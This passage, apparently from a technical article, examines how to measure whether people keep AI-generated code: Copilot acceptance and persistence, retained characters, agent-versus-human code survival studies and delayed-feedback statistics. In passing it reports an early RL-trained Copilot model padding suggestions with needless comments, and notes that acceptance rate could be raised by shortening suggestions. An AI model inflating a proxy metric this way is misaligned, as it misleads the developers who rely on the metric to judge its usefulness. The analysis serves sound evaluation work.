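| Unchanged after 5 minutes | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.22 | 0.04 |

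Acceptance rate correlated best with how productive people felt, and longer waiting periods generally did worse than shorter ones, though the gap between 0.24 and 0.23 hardly matters. The right-hand column is more informative than the middle one, which mixes persistence with acceptance because people can only keep suggestions they have accepted. Among accepted suggestions, the share that people kept for ten minutes had no correlation with how productive they felt. Adding the share unchanged after 30 seconds to a person's acceptance rate did not significantly improve the researchers' prediction.

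Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to do better. They explain the result by saying that a suggestion can be useful as a template even if the programmer rewrites it. GitHub's *Research: How GitHub Copilot helps improve developer productivity* likewise concludes that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion that gave them a suitable starting point. One programmer wrote online about deleting a correct function for evaluating a polynomial, typing a new name to request a faster method, and getting that method with one small error. The deleted function scores zero for persistence, although it may have helped the programmer see what to ask for.

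### Why the survey does not settle the matter

The survey measured whether people felt productive, and nobody checked whether their code was correct. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which programmers liked Copilot but did not finish tasks measurably faster.

Even the best measure, with a correlation of 0.24, accounted for only about 6% of the variation in respondents' productivity scores. The respondents were also volunteers who were still using the preview, so many people who disliked Copilot had probably already stopped using it.

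Differences in how readily people accept suggestions may also make persistence look less useful than it is. Suppose Copilot shows two programmers 1,000 suggestions each. A cautious one accepts 100 and keeps 90, while a more adventurous one accepts 400 and keeps 240. The second programmer has the lower persistence rate (60% against 90%) but gets far more code from Copilot, and might well report a larger gain. Persistence could therefore help in deciding which model gives the same people better code, even if it doesn't predict which people feel productive.

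Acceptance rate also partly measures habit. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects that had accepted many before. Someone who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and also give it higher ratings, so the correlation of 0.24 does not show that a new model with a higher acceptance rate would make anyone more productive.

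Acceptance is also a poor measure of correctness, at least among beginners. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 students a completion tool that sometimes offered a deliberately misleading line, such as one that decreased a counter the student needed to increase. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the misleading ones (a correlation of 0.73). That correlation is partly automatic, since anyone who accepts everything will accept the misleading lines too. But students' acceptance rates were almost unrelated to the number of tests their finished programs passed (−0.10).

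For durable acceptance, the most serious limitation of GitHub's survey is the ten-minute wait. After ten minutes the programmer is often still writing the function, and an edit may just be the next step in the work. The survey is good evidence against using very short-term persistence to predict individual programmers' satisfaction, but it doesn't tell us about code that a team has kept for three months.

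### Accepted and retained characters

Ziegler and colleagues also warned against optimising acceptance rate, because Copilot could probably raise it just by cutting its suggestions in half. GitHub later had a similar experience, so it chose a new Copilot model, announced in October 2025, partly by the number of *accepted and retained characters*. According to GitHub, the new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

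The measure is a product of four things:

retained characters = suggestions shown × acceptance rate × average length × share of characters kept

Here the average length is that of an accepted suggestion. An invented example shows how the measure can disagree with acceptance rate:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suggestions accepted | 350 | 250 |
| Average length of an accepted suggestion | 20 characters | 60 characters |
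| Share of accepted characters kept | 90% | 70% |
| Accepted and retained characters | 6,300 | 10,500 |
| Accepted characters later deleted | 700 | 4,500 |

Model A has the higher acceptance rate, but Model B leaves more text in the program. Model A also has the larger share of characters kept, so two measures that could both be called "retention" rank the models in opposite order. Which model is better depends on how much trouble it is to delete 4,500 characters and on whether Model B's extra text is useful. If Model B added a needless comment to every accepted suggestion, and programmers left the comments in, its count of kept characters would rise further. GitHub had this problem with an early version trained by reinforcement learning, which added too many comments.

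GitHub's published figures do not establish that more of each suggestion stays in the final code, although GitHub presents its 20% increase in retained characters that way. If Copilot showed the same number of suggestions as before, the 20% increase and the 12% higher acceptance rate together imply about 7% more retained characters per accepted suggestion (1.20/1.12 ≈ 1.07). Longer suggestions could account for all of that 7%. The new model was also faster, so Copilot may have shown more suggestions, which would make the increase per accepted suggestion smaller.

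The acceptance rate can also rise because a tool makes fewer suggestions. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes a model that predicts where a programmer will make the next change. In the model's November 2025 release, the acceptance rate rose by 26.5% while the rate at which Copilot showed suggestions fell by 24.5%. If these are relative changes and the second rate counts suggestions per opportunity, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions per opportunity (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96). Fewer interruptions may well be worth that, but someone who saw only the acceptance rate could infer a large increase in useful work.

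### When the two measures disagreed

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published newer data in November 2026. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) also gives the waiting periods that GitHub's post left out. It defines accepted and retained characters as the average number of characters each user accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes. Each user's total is capped at 35,000, so a few very active users cannot dominate the average.

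Microsoft wanted to replace two models, one that completed code at the cursor and one that suggested edits elsewhere, with a single model. It randomly assigned users of its VS Code editor to the old or new system. Most of its tests ran for at least a week. It tried the new model first on its own and then, in a separate test, together with changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions. The results below are changes relative to the old system, with 95% confidence intervals:

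| Measure | New model alone | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |

The new model alone performed about as well as the old system on accepted suggestions, but developers kept fewer characters and dismissed more suggestions. With the editor changes, the loss in retained characters was small enough to be due to chance, and Microsoft released that version. However, the confidence interval at 30 seconds still includes a loss of nearly 9%, and Microsoft cautions that a non-significant difference does not prove two systems equal.

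The drop in retained characters may not mean that suggestions became less useful. Microsoft notes that the measure counts the volume of retained text, so it can change with the length of suggestions even if people keep the same share. Microsoft also surveyed about 200 of the most active users during an internal test of the new system. Of the 25 who replied, 3 thought suggestions had improved, 22 noticed no difference and none thought they had become worse. Twenty-five replies are too few to rule out a modest decline, and the respondents knew they were in an experiment.

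In another test, Microsoft kept the same model and changed only how Copilot displayed suggestions. Copilot normally shows the first part of a suggestion while the rest is still arriving. When Microsoft turned this off, accepted suggestions fell by 10.2%, but retained characters at 30 seconds changed by only −1.3% ± 5.5. Retained characters may therefore be less sensitive than acceptances to how the editor presents a suggestion, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

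Checking after five minutes instead of thirty seconds made little difference. Microsoft reports both figures for eight comparisons, and they are within two percentage points of each other in every one. A company that wants to learn something new from a second check probably has to wait much longer, until after code review or release. But Microsoft put 24 candidate models into live tests, and a 90-day wait would have added three months to each round.

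It is also unclear whether retained characters increase with correctness. Microsoft compared its live results with a benchmark that runs unit tests on completed code. Models that scored higher on multi-line completions tended to have slightly better results for retained characters, but the rank correlations were between 0.07 and 0.36, and none was statistically significant. Each phase of the project had only about ten experiments, so the comparison could easily miss a real relationship.

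### Cursor's semantic search test

Cursor has used retention to evaluate *semantic search*, a feature of its coding agent that finds code by its meaning instead of by exact words. If someone asks where a program resets passwords, semantic search might find a function called "issue_recovery_token", which a search for "password" would miss. The software splits the project into pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar numbers.

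In 2025 Cursor compared agents with and without semantic search and reported that code retention was 0.3% higher with it. According to *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code* (Rogut, 2026), the increase was 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files, and users made 2.2% more dissatisfied follow-up requests when semantic search was off. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which supplies Cursor's search database.

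These effects are much smaller than those in Cursor's own benchmark, where semantic search improved the accuracy of answers by about 12.5% on average. This is partly because many real requests don't need a search. If the feature helps with one request in ten and raises retention by 3% on those requests, the average increase is 0.3%. If semantic search made no difference in small codebases, then based on the two retention figures, about an eighth of the code in the test came from large ones.

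Detecting small effects also requires a lot of data. Suppose people normally keep 80% of an agent's contributions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.3 percentage points, a company would need about 280,000 independent contributions in each group. For a rise of 2.6 points, it would need about 3,500. The real numbers would be higher because each person's decisions tend to resemble one another. A popular product can collect this much data, but a single software team usually can't.

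The choice of measure also affects how much data a test needs. In the 2022 Copilot records, the number of accepted characters varied far more between users (a standard deviation of 129% of the average) than the share of accepted suggestions they kept (about 35%). Detecting the same percentage change would therefore take more than ten times as many users if the test measured accepted characters. An effect the size of Cursor's 2.6% would have fallen within the margins of error of Microsoft's tests.

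If agents write a million lines and people normally keep 80% of them, an increase of 0.3% means that people keep about 2,400 more lines. An individual programmer would never notice, but the feature might still be worthwhile for Cursor, depending mainly on what it costs to run. The fall in dissatisfied requests makes it more likely that people kept the extra code because it was better, and not just because they hadn't looked at it.

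### Details that change the result

To interpret Cursor's 2.6%, outsiders would need to know whether it is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and how long Cursor waited before measuring retention. If retention started at 80%, for example, a relative increase of 2.6% would bring it to 82.1%, while a rise of 2.6 percentage points would bring it to 82.6%.

Retention is also harder to measure for agents, because they often rewrite their own work. Suppose a user asks for a login page, then says the button is in the wrong place, and the agent replaces 50 of its 200 lines. A company could count those 50 lines as lost, which penalises the agent for needing a correction. Or it could wait until the user has finished and count only the final version, which measures how well the finished work lasts.

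Companies also have to decide how to treat changes that the user rejects outright. If a company counts them as zero, the retention score also measures initial approval. If it leaves them out, an agent can raise its score by producing work that people either keep whole or reject at once.

Some teams still rely on measures that would not change if programmers accepted code and deleted it a minute later. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports a live test in which a faster editing model increased accepted lines per user by 9.6%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) relies mainly on the share of all written symbols that came from completions, along with the rates at which users accept or cancel completions.

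A company that reports retained characters could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing the four factors in the formula separately for each waiting period. Readers could then tell whether people had kept a larger share of the AI's work or the AI had written more.

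## Comparing AI code with human code after merge

GitHub's measurements stop a few minutes after a programmer accepts a suggestion. Several groups of researchers have tracked agent code (code attributed to an AI coding agent) for weeks or months after a merge. Some found that it stays unchanged for longer than human code, while others found that it changes sooner or needs more fixes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they measured these outcomes, but there is some evidence that agent code needs more bug fixes even when it lasts as long as human code.

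### The claim that AI code is disposable

GitClear analysed about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn was rising as AI coding assistants spread. If AI code caused the rise, developers might be using the time they saved writing code to rewrite it. But GitClear measured churn across all code, so the increase could have had other causes.

*Will It Survive?* tested the claim that agent code is disposable, using code with a recorded author. In the first 14 days after a merge, later commits changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of lines from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and 8.3% of lines from four agents that developers usually supervise more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). If the claim were true, the gap between agent and human code should have been much larger.

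### How long lines last

The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 agent pull requests on GitHub and a much smaller sample of human ones. In 215 established projects, the researchers compared agent-written lines only with human-written lines from the same project and gave each pull request equal weight.

By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. The hazard ratio for agent lines relative to human lines was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning agent lines were changed at a lower rate. Most of the difference came from Copilot (0.75) and Codex (0.69), while Devin's ratio of 0.95 was compatible with no difference. When each line counted equally, the overall ratio was 0.91 and the interval widened to 0.69 to 1.20, also compatible with no difference.

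This paper revises a version from January 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) summarises the January version as finding that agent code changed less often than human code, but that changes to agent code, unlike changes to human code, more often corrected faults than adapted the code to new conditions. The revised version supports the first finding only when each pull request is given equal weight. It finds that the reasons for change are nearly the same for agent and human code. Keyword rules labelled 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code as bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code.

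Xia and Miller tracked 182 projects that had used agents for at least three months. By the end of May 2026, 75.8% of agent lines had survived, compared with 65.6% of human lines. But the agent lines were newer on average, so they had had less time to change. When Xia and Miller compared lines of the same age within each project, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.45, which does not show a difference in either direction. Results also varied widely between projects.

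Popescu and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion about AI code. According to Rahman and colleagues' description of the study, Popescu's team took the first commit of each pull request from five agents and checked whether its added lines were unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines slightly more often than commits from any of the agents. Requiring every line to survive is a strict test for large commits.

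### Reverts and follow-up fixes

A revert is usually a clearer rejection than an ordinary edit. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts in the 90 days after 26,283 merges:

| Author | Pull requests with a revert |
|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate. The large gap between those two agents is a good reason not to treat all agent code as one category.

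However, the method may not always have matched a revert to the right pull request. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched later commits to that file for messages that looked like reverts. A commit that undid someone else's change to the same file could therefore be counted as a revert of that pull request, which would make pull requests that touched frequently edited files look worse. The method would also miss changes that developers undid without saying so in the commit message.

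Codex's low revert rate may also partly reflect the projects that used it. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, where all five agents together had 9,750 pull requests. The revert analysis included 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 45% of those came from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. Some of those projects may rarely revert anything.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired earlier ones. A later pull request was a candidate if it merged in the same project within 30 days, was labeled as a fix, and edited at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers judged a sample of the candidates, and a language model judged the rest. About 22.9% of merged agent pull requests had a candidate, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the earlier pull request.

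During the period that the data covered for both groups, 3.68% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of human merges (95 of 4,063) needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is only about 1.3 merges per 100, but a verified fix is much better evidence of a fault than a changed line.

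The ratio of 1.62 may be too high, because the researchers could find a fix only if it was among the pull requests in their data. AIDev has only about eight human pull requests for each project in its human sample, so it probably misses many fixes by people. People made 89.1% of the fixes that the researchers found for human merges, so leaving out fixes by people would lower the count for human merges more than the count for agent merges.

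### Eighty-eight versions of one comparison

In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement could come from method. They identified nine choices that these studies have to make:

- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to leave out
- what to count, and how much weight to give it
- which edits count as changes
- how to determine the reason for a change
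- whether to compare code within projects or across them
- whether to treat lines from the same project as independent
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it

They then used a *specification curve*, which shows the results of every workable combination of choices (each called a specification) in order of size. They varied how they tracked and selected lines, whether they counted lines, pull requests or blocks, which edits counted as changes, and whether they compared code within projects or across them. This gave 22 specifications within projects and 22 across them for Devin, and the same number for the supervised agents, for a total of 88. For each one, they recorded whether agent code changed significantly later than human code, significantly sooner, or neither.

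They also calculated the uncertainty of each result in three ways. The table shows the number of specifications for Devin that gave each verdict:

| What the analysis treats as independent | Across projects: later / no difference / sooner | Within projects: later / no difference / sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Each line or block | 5 / 2 / 15 | 11 / 4 / 7 |
| Each pull request | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 20 / 1 |
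| Each project | 1 / 18 / 3 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The rows differ only in their margin of error. If a researcher treated lines as independent, most of the comparisons across projects would support a finding that Devin's code changes sooner, while half of the comparisons within projects would support a finding that it changes later. Clustering by project removes nearly all of these findings.

The three remaining "sooner" results are no more than Rahman and colleagues found when they shuffled the labels. But only 31 projects contained both AI and human code, so the comparison within projects could have missed even a twofold difference.

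The results for the supervised agents were more consistent. With errors clustered by project, their code changed later than human code in 13 of the 22 specifications across projects and 11 of the 22 within them. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 specifications. Shuffled labels rarely produced as many "later" verdicts (probability 0.008 in each case). Most of this effect came from Copilot, whose code had a hazard ratio of 0.65 within projects. Codex had looked just as durable in *Will It Survive?*, but when each line counted once and errors were clustered by project, its ratio was 0.83, with an interval that included 1.

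### The published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five other studies to their own data. They could only approximate those designs, because their data lacked some of what the original researchers had used.

| Study | Published result | Similar design on the new data | Effect of a further change, or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | No significant difference in survival; more bug fixing in agent code | No significant difference in survival | The estimate for bug fixing is below or above the human level, depending on how the reasons are labelled |
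| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits keep all their lines more often than any agent's | Lines from Claude Code and Devin last less well than human lines; lines from Codex and Copilot last better | Within projects, only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
| Kraishan | Files changed by Copilot and Claude Code need fewer later commits, relative to the size of the change | The same for Copilot but not Claude Code | Allowing for differences between projects, no agent differs |
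| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent merges have higher odds of a follow-up fix | Agent merges have slightly lower odds of any change, but not significantly | The data did not identify verified fixes, so this does not test the result |
| Sawada and colleagues | People make about 83% of later commits to files that agents created | 88.2% | The share depends on what counts as one change and on the waiting period |

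In the new results, several differences between agents and people shrank or disappeared when the comparison stayed within projects, so Popescu and colleagues' finding may partly reflect which projects used which agents. The new results do not prove the original ones wrong, because they cover different projects and dates.

### How equal survival can hide more bug fixing

In Xia and Miller's data, agent and human code had similar total survival, but bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines by 180 days after the merge. The rate of all corrective changes, which also include security fixes and reverts, was 1.49 times as high for agent code as for human code.

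Total survival can hide this because bug fixes are a small share of all changes. In Xia and Miller's data, commits for formatting, releases or build settings changed agent lines less often than human lines. The table shows how the two differences could cancel out. The first row uses their figures, and the other rows are invented.

| Reason for the first change within 180 days | Per 1,000 human lines | Per 1,000 agent lines |
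|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 27 | 40 |
| Formatting, releases and build settings | 33 | 20 |
| Everything else | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 250 | 250 |

Both groups have a retention rate of 75%, although bug fixes changed nearly half as many agent lines again.

Fixing bugs may also take up more of a project's time as agent code accumulates. Xia and Miller found that when the agent share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month, the odds that a commit in the next month was a bug fix were about 8% higher. The increase was similar when they counted only commits by people. This is a correlation, and a fast-growing project might have both more agent code and more bugs.

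Some faults lead to no changes because nobody has noticed them. Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each commit and found 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agent code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. Kraishan searched for risky patterns in three programming languages and found them in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. The two studies used different tools and counted different things, so they do not show which code is safer.

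### Deciding why someone changed the code

Researchers usually infer the reason for a change from the commit message, which can cause large errors. *Will It Survive?* gives the example of a program that searches for "auth" to find security work but also matches "Co-authored-by", a line agents often add to their commits. When the researchers allowed such partial matches, 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code appeared to be preventive work, such as security or testing, compared with 18.8% for human code. When they matched only whole words, the figures were 3.9% and 3.5%.

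Xia and Miller used a more elaborate method. Their program scored each commit by the types of file it changed, any standard prefix in the message such as "fix:", and keywords. A language model handled the unclear cases. One of the researchers labelled 100 commits by hand, and the program scored 0.94 out of 1 for agreement with those labels.

Rahman and colleagues compared how keyword rules and three language models classified 5,303 commits. The rules labelled 584 commits as bug fixes that all three models placed in the same other category. The reverse happened only 57 times. By the rules' labels, people also seemed to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but none of the models' labels confirmed this. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that bug fixes made up 24.0% of the commits that changed supervised agents' code, 24.4% of those that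 changed Devin's code and 23.6% of those that changed human code.

These nearly equal shares do not contradict Xia and Miller, because bug fixes can make up the same share of later commits but occur at different rates per line. Suppose 1,000 agent lines receive 100 later commits, of which 24 are bug fixes, while 1,000 human lines receive 75, of which 18 are bug fixes. Bug fixes make up 24% of the commits in both cases, but the agent lines needed a third more fixes.

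Rahman and colleagues also estimated the rate of bug fixing, but the result depended on how changes were labeled. The hazard ratio for corrective changes to agent code was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language-model labels, and neither was significant. The language models agreed much better with human labels, so 1.37 is the more credible estimate, and like Xia and Miller's 1.49, it is above 1. Together with the follow-up fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, this makes it more likely than not that agent code in these projects needed somewhat more repair than human code, though the evidence is too weak to give a reliable figure.

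Even if the label is correct, the changed line may not have been at fault. A programmer fixing a bug may also tidy the surrounding code or need to adjust a correct function that calls the broken one. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 15% of bug fixes included unrelated changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues largely avoided this problem by checking whether each fix repaired the earlier change itself, but could do so only for a narrow set of fixes.

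### Who makes the change

Researchers also disagree about whether people or agents maintain agent code:

| Study | What it counted | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Sawada and colleagues | Later commits to 508 files that agents created | People, 83.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that first changed lines of agent code | People, 87.7% |
| Xia and Miller | Changed lines of agent code | Agents, nearly half |
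| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes to agent pull requests | The same agent, 69.6%; a person, 27.4%; another agent or bot, 3.0% |

Some of these results are compatible, because people could do most of the later work on agent code even if agents make most of the direct repairs soon after a merge. Xia and Miller also chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them until May 2026, so agents had more opportunity to work on the code.

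The results also depend on the waiting period and on whether pull requests or lines are counted. Rahman and colleagues found that agents made 29.9% of the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code within seven days, but only 5.7% of all line changes over the full period. Agents were not the main maintainers in any version of the analysis. When an agent changed agent-written code, it was almost always the agent that had written it.

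Some work that researchers attribute to people may come from agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that Codex usually commits code under the developer's own account and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any mark of the agent. Rahman and colleagues identified authors mainly by account name, so they would have counted much of Codex's later work as human. By contrast, the data behind the 69.6% figure probably miss many fixes by people.

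When measuring durable acceptance, it matters who changed the code and why. The median time between a merge and an agent's change to its own code was 2.8 days for Devin and 42 days for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 such commits from each agent and judged that 14 of Devin's and 6 of Copilot's continued the original feature or fix, or were the next in a series of similar jobs. If Devin replaces its own code to finish a feature, the deletion is not a human judgment that the first version was bad.

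But a change by an agent can also follow from a human judgment. A developer who notices a bug may ask the agent to fix it, and the project's history will show only the agent's commit. To use the change as feedback, a company would also need the developer's request. Companies that make coding agents often have these requests, but researchers who study public projects usually don't.

### Task selection and uncertain authorship

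None of these studies randomly assigned tasks to agents and people. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 41.3% of the supervised agents' pull requests and 35.0% of the human ones. About 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines were in test files, which tend to change later, compared with 24.1% of human lines. The overall hazard ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.88 after adjusting for each file's history and type, and was 0.87 when comparing only pull requests of the same type in the same project. Some of the apparent durability of agent code therefore comes from the work developers give agents. None of the studies measured task difficulty, which might matter more.

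Merge dates may also explain the difference. The median merge date was June 18, 2025 for the supervised agents and April 9 for people, so the researchers also compared agent and human code merged in the same project and month. The hazard ratio for the supervised agents rose from 0.76 to 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few project-months contained both kinds of code, but it is consistent with little real difference.

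All these studies also start with code that a project has accepted. Rahman and colleagues note that projects reject agent pull requests more often than human ones, so the agent code that remains has passed a stricter selection. With careful reviewers, even a poor agent's merged code could last, so its survival is weak evidence of the average quality of what agents write.

Authorship is uncertain for both the AI code and the human code. *Will It Survive?* checked 325 merged agent pull requests by hand. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, a person had made them all in 6.2%, both had contributed in 21.8%, and the rest were unclear. Removing the sampled pull requests found to be human work hardly changed the result, but any outside the sample stayed in the data.

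It is harder to verify that code is human-written. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of the supposedly human pull requests showed signs of AI use that AIDev had missed. A programmer who copies code from a chatbot or accepts Copilot's suggestions may leave no sign. Mixing AI code into the human group usually makes the two groups look more alike, so AI code in both groups could partly explain a finding of no difference. This problem is probably worse in Xia and Miller's more recent data.

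The results may also be out of date, because the pull requests in AIDev end in July 2025 and the agents have changed considerably since then. Rahman and colleagues could not simply extend their comparison to newer versions, because in the first half of 2026 Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 projects they studied.

### Checks for a reader

A few questions help in judging a claim that AI code lasts longer, or less long, than human code:

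1. Does the human code come from the same projects? In one project that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits changed 17.2% of 332 agent lines and 93.2% of 296 human lines. In another, they changed 73.3% of 30 agent lines but only 1.3% of 1,068 human lines. An average can depend heavily on which projects the researchers include.
2. How many projects contain both kinds of code, and do the margins of error reflect that number?
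3. Does each line count equally, or each pull request? If lines do, the researchers should report how much of the code came from the largest pull requests.
4. What counts as failure? Reverts, verified fixes and edits of any kind measure different things, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.
5. Did anyone read a sample of the changes? When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked their candidate fixes, about four in five of the agent merges that had seemed to need a fix turned out not to have a verified one.
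6. How large is the difference in absolute terms? "62% higher odds" sounds more alarming than 1.3 extra fixes per 100 merges.
7. Which agents wrote the code, when, and for what tasks? A result for Copilot in mid-2025 may not apply to another agent or to a later version of Copilot.
8. Does the result hold when the researchers make a different reasonable choice? If they report only one analysis, a reader cannot tell.

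## Learning before the verdict arrives

Researchers who compare AI code with human code can wait for the results, but a company improving a model must choose the next version while most of the evidence about the current one is still missing. Online advertisers have worked on a similar problem for years. Someone who clicks on an advertisement today may not buy anything for three weeks, but the advertiser must decide now how much to bid for the next viewer. Many of the advertisers' methods also suit contributions that people keep or remove, though some of the assumptions need changing.

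### Removals that have not happened yet

Recent work looks better than it is, because people have not yet removed everything they are going to remove. For advertisers, recent clicks look worse than they are, because some conversions (purchases or other actions that an advertiser wants) have not happened yet. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in one public dataset, 58.7% of conversions came within a day of the click and the rest came over the following month. An advertiser who waits 30 days for every result trains on stale data, but counting every click without a conversion as a failure before then gives wrong labels to the clicks that convert later.

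Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with this by adding a second model for the length of the delay. To adapt it to removals, let p be the chance that people will eventually remove a contribution. Suppose that the delay before a removal follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that it averages 1/λ days. A contribution can still be present at age a for two reasons. Either people will never remove it, which has probability 1 − p, or they will remove it but have not done so yet, which has probability p·e^(−λa). Dividing the second probability by the total gives

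chance of later removal = p·e^(−λa) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λa))

With a 30% chance of eventual removal and an average delay of 20 days, the results are:

| Age of the contribution | Share removed so far | Chance that a surviving contribution will be removed later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0% | 30% |
| 10 days | 11.8% | 20.6% |
| 20 days | 19.0% | 13.6% |
| 60 days | 28.5% | 2.1% |
| 90 days | 29.7% | 0.5% |

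A company that released a new model ten days ago could easily misread such figures. People have removed 11.8% of the new model's first contributions and 28.5% of the old model's 60-day-old ones, although both will end up at 30%. Comparing both models at day 10 avoids the mistake. The delay model also gives each recent contribution its own forecast, which a developer can use as a training label. A contribution that has survived ten days counts as 0.206 of a removal and 0.794 of a success.

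In practice, p and λ depend on features of the contribution, such as its length and project. A developer estimates both by finding the values that make the history so far most likely. A contribution removed on day d multiplies the likelihood by p·λ·e^(−λd), and one still present at age a multiplies it by 1 − p + p·e^(−λa). *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) uses a related method that alternates between estimating how likely each undecided case is to convert and refitting the model to those estimates.

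Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, point out that Chapelle's model is slow to fit. They instead fit an ordinary model that treats every current status as final, then correct it for the share of eventual conversions that should have arrived by now. In the example, 39.3% of eventual removals happen within ten days. If people have removed 11.8% of the work by then, the eventual rate is 11.8/39.3, or 30%.

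### Where the advertising model fits badly

The advertising model assumes that nobody reverses a conversion, that the chance of one stays fixed, and that almost none happen after a known limit such as 30 days. Removals break all three assumptions to some degree. Wikipedia editors restore deleted text, a project can appoint a stricter maintainer, and someone may delete a line of code after ten years. A developer can set a limit by defining p as the chance of removal within 180 days, for example, and can count restored work as kept if it is there on the last day.

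The exponential delay is a more serious problem. It assumes that doomed work is removed at a steady rate, whereas real removals tend to come quickly at first and then slow down. Suppose that half of the removals take 2 days on average and the other half take 38, which keeps the overall average at 20. A contribution that has lasted 10 days then has a 14.2% chance of later removal, compared with 20.6% under the exponential model. One that has lasted 60 days has a 4.2% chance, compared with 2.1%. The exponential model would therefore overestimate the risk for new work and underestimate it for old work. Safari and colleagues also allow for a Weibull distribution, whose rate can fall over time.

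Early data also can't separate a few quick removals from many slow ones. If people eventually remove 30% of the work, with an average delay of 20 days, they will have removed 6.6% by day 5 and 11.8% by day 10. If they eventually remove 60%, with an average delay of about 46 days, the figures are 6.2% and 11.8%. A company with only ten days of data would struggle to tell these cases apart, though people eventually remove twice as much work in the second. The company needs older contributions to learn how long removals take, and it has to assume that removals of the new model's work take about as long.

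Companies that train continuously can use a simpler correction called fake negative calibration. They immediately add every new contribution to the training data as a success, and add it again as a removal if people later remove it. If people remove 30 of 100 contributions, the data contain 100 successes and 30 removals, so the model learns a removal rate of 30/130, or 23.1%. Dividing that by the remaining 76.9% recovers the true 30%. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compares this correction with four other ways of training on late labels, including Chapelle's. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, also train on confirmed negatives, which here would be contributions that have lasted the full waiting period.

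### Late labels for software bugs

*Just-in-time defect prediction* is closer to durable acceptance than advertising is. When a programmer makes a commit, it estimates whether that commit will introduce a bug. To get training labels, researchers look for later bug fixes and use `git blame` to find the commits that wrote the faulty lines. They can label a commit "buggy" on the day someone fixes the bug, but no event ever confirms that a commit is clean.

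A common compromise is to label a commit clean after a fixed wait and change the label if someone finds a bug later. A short wait mislabels many buggy commits as clean, while a long wait leaves only old commits to learn from. If 30% of commits were buggy and fixes took 20 days on average, a "clean" label would be wrong 13.6% of the time if given on day 20 and 2.1% if given on day 60.

Late labels can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose a researcher trains a bug predictor on commits made up to December and tests it on January's. A December commit may be labeled "buggy" only because someone fixed it in March, so no team could have trained on that label in January. A fair test goes through the commits in date order and, at each date, trains only on labels that existed then. The same rule should apply to any model that predicts whether people will keep an AI's work.

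### How much delay slows learning

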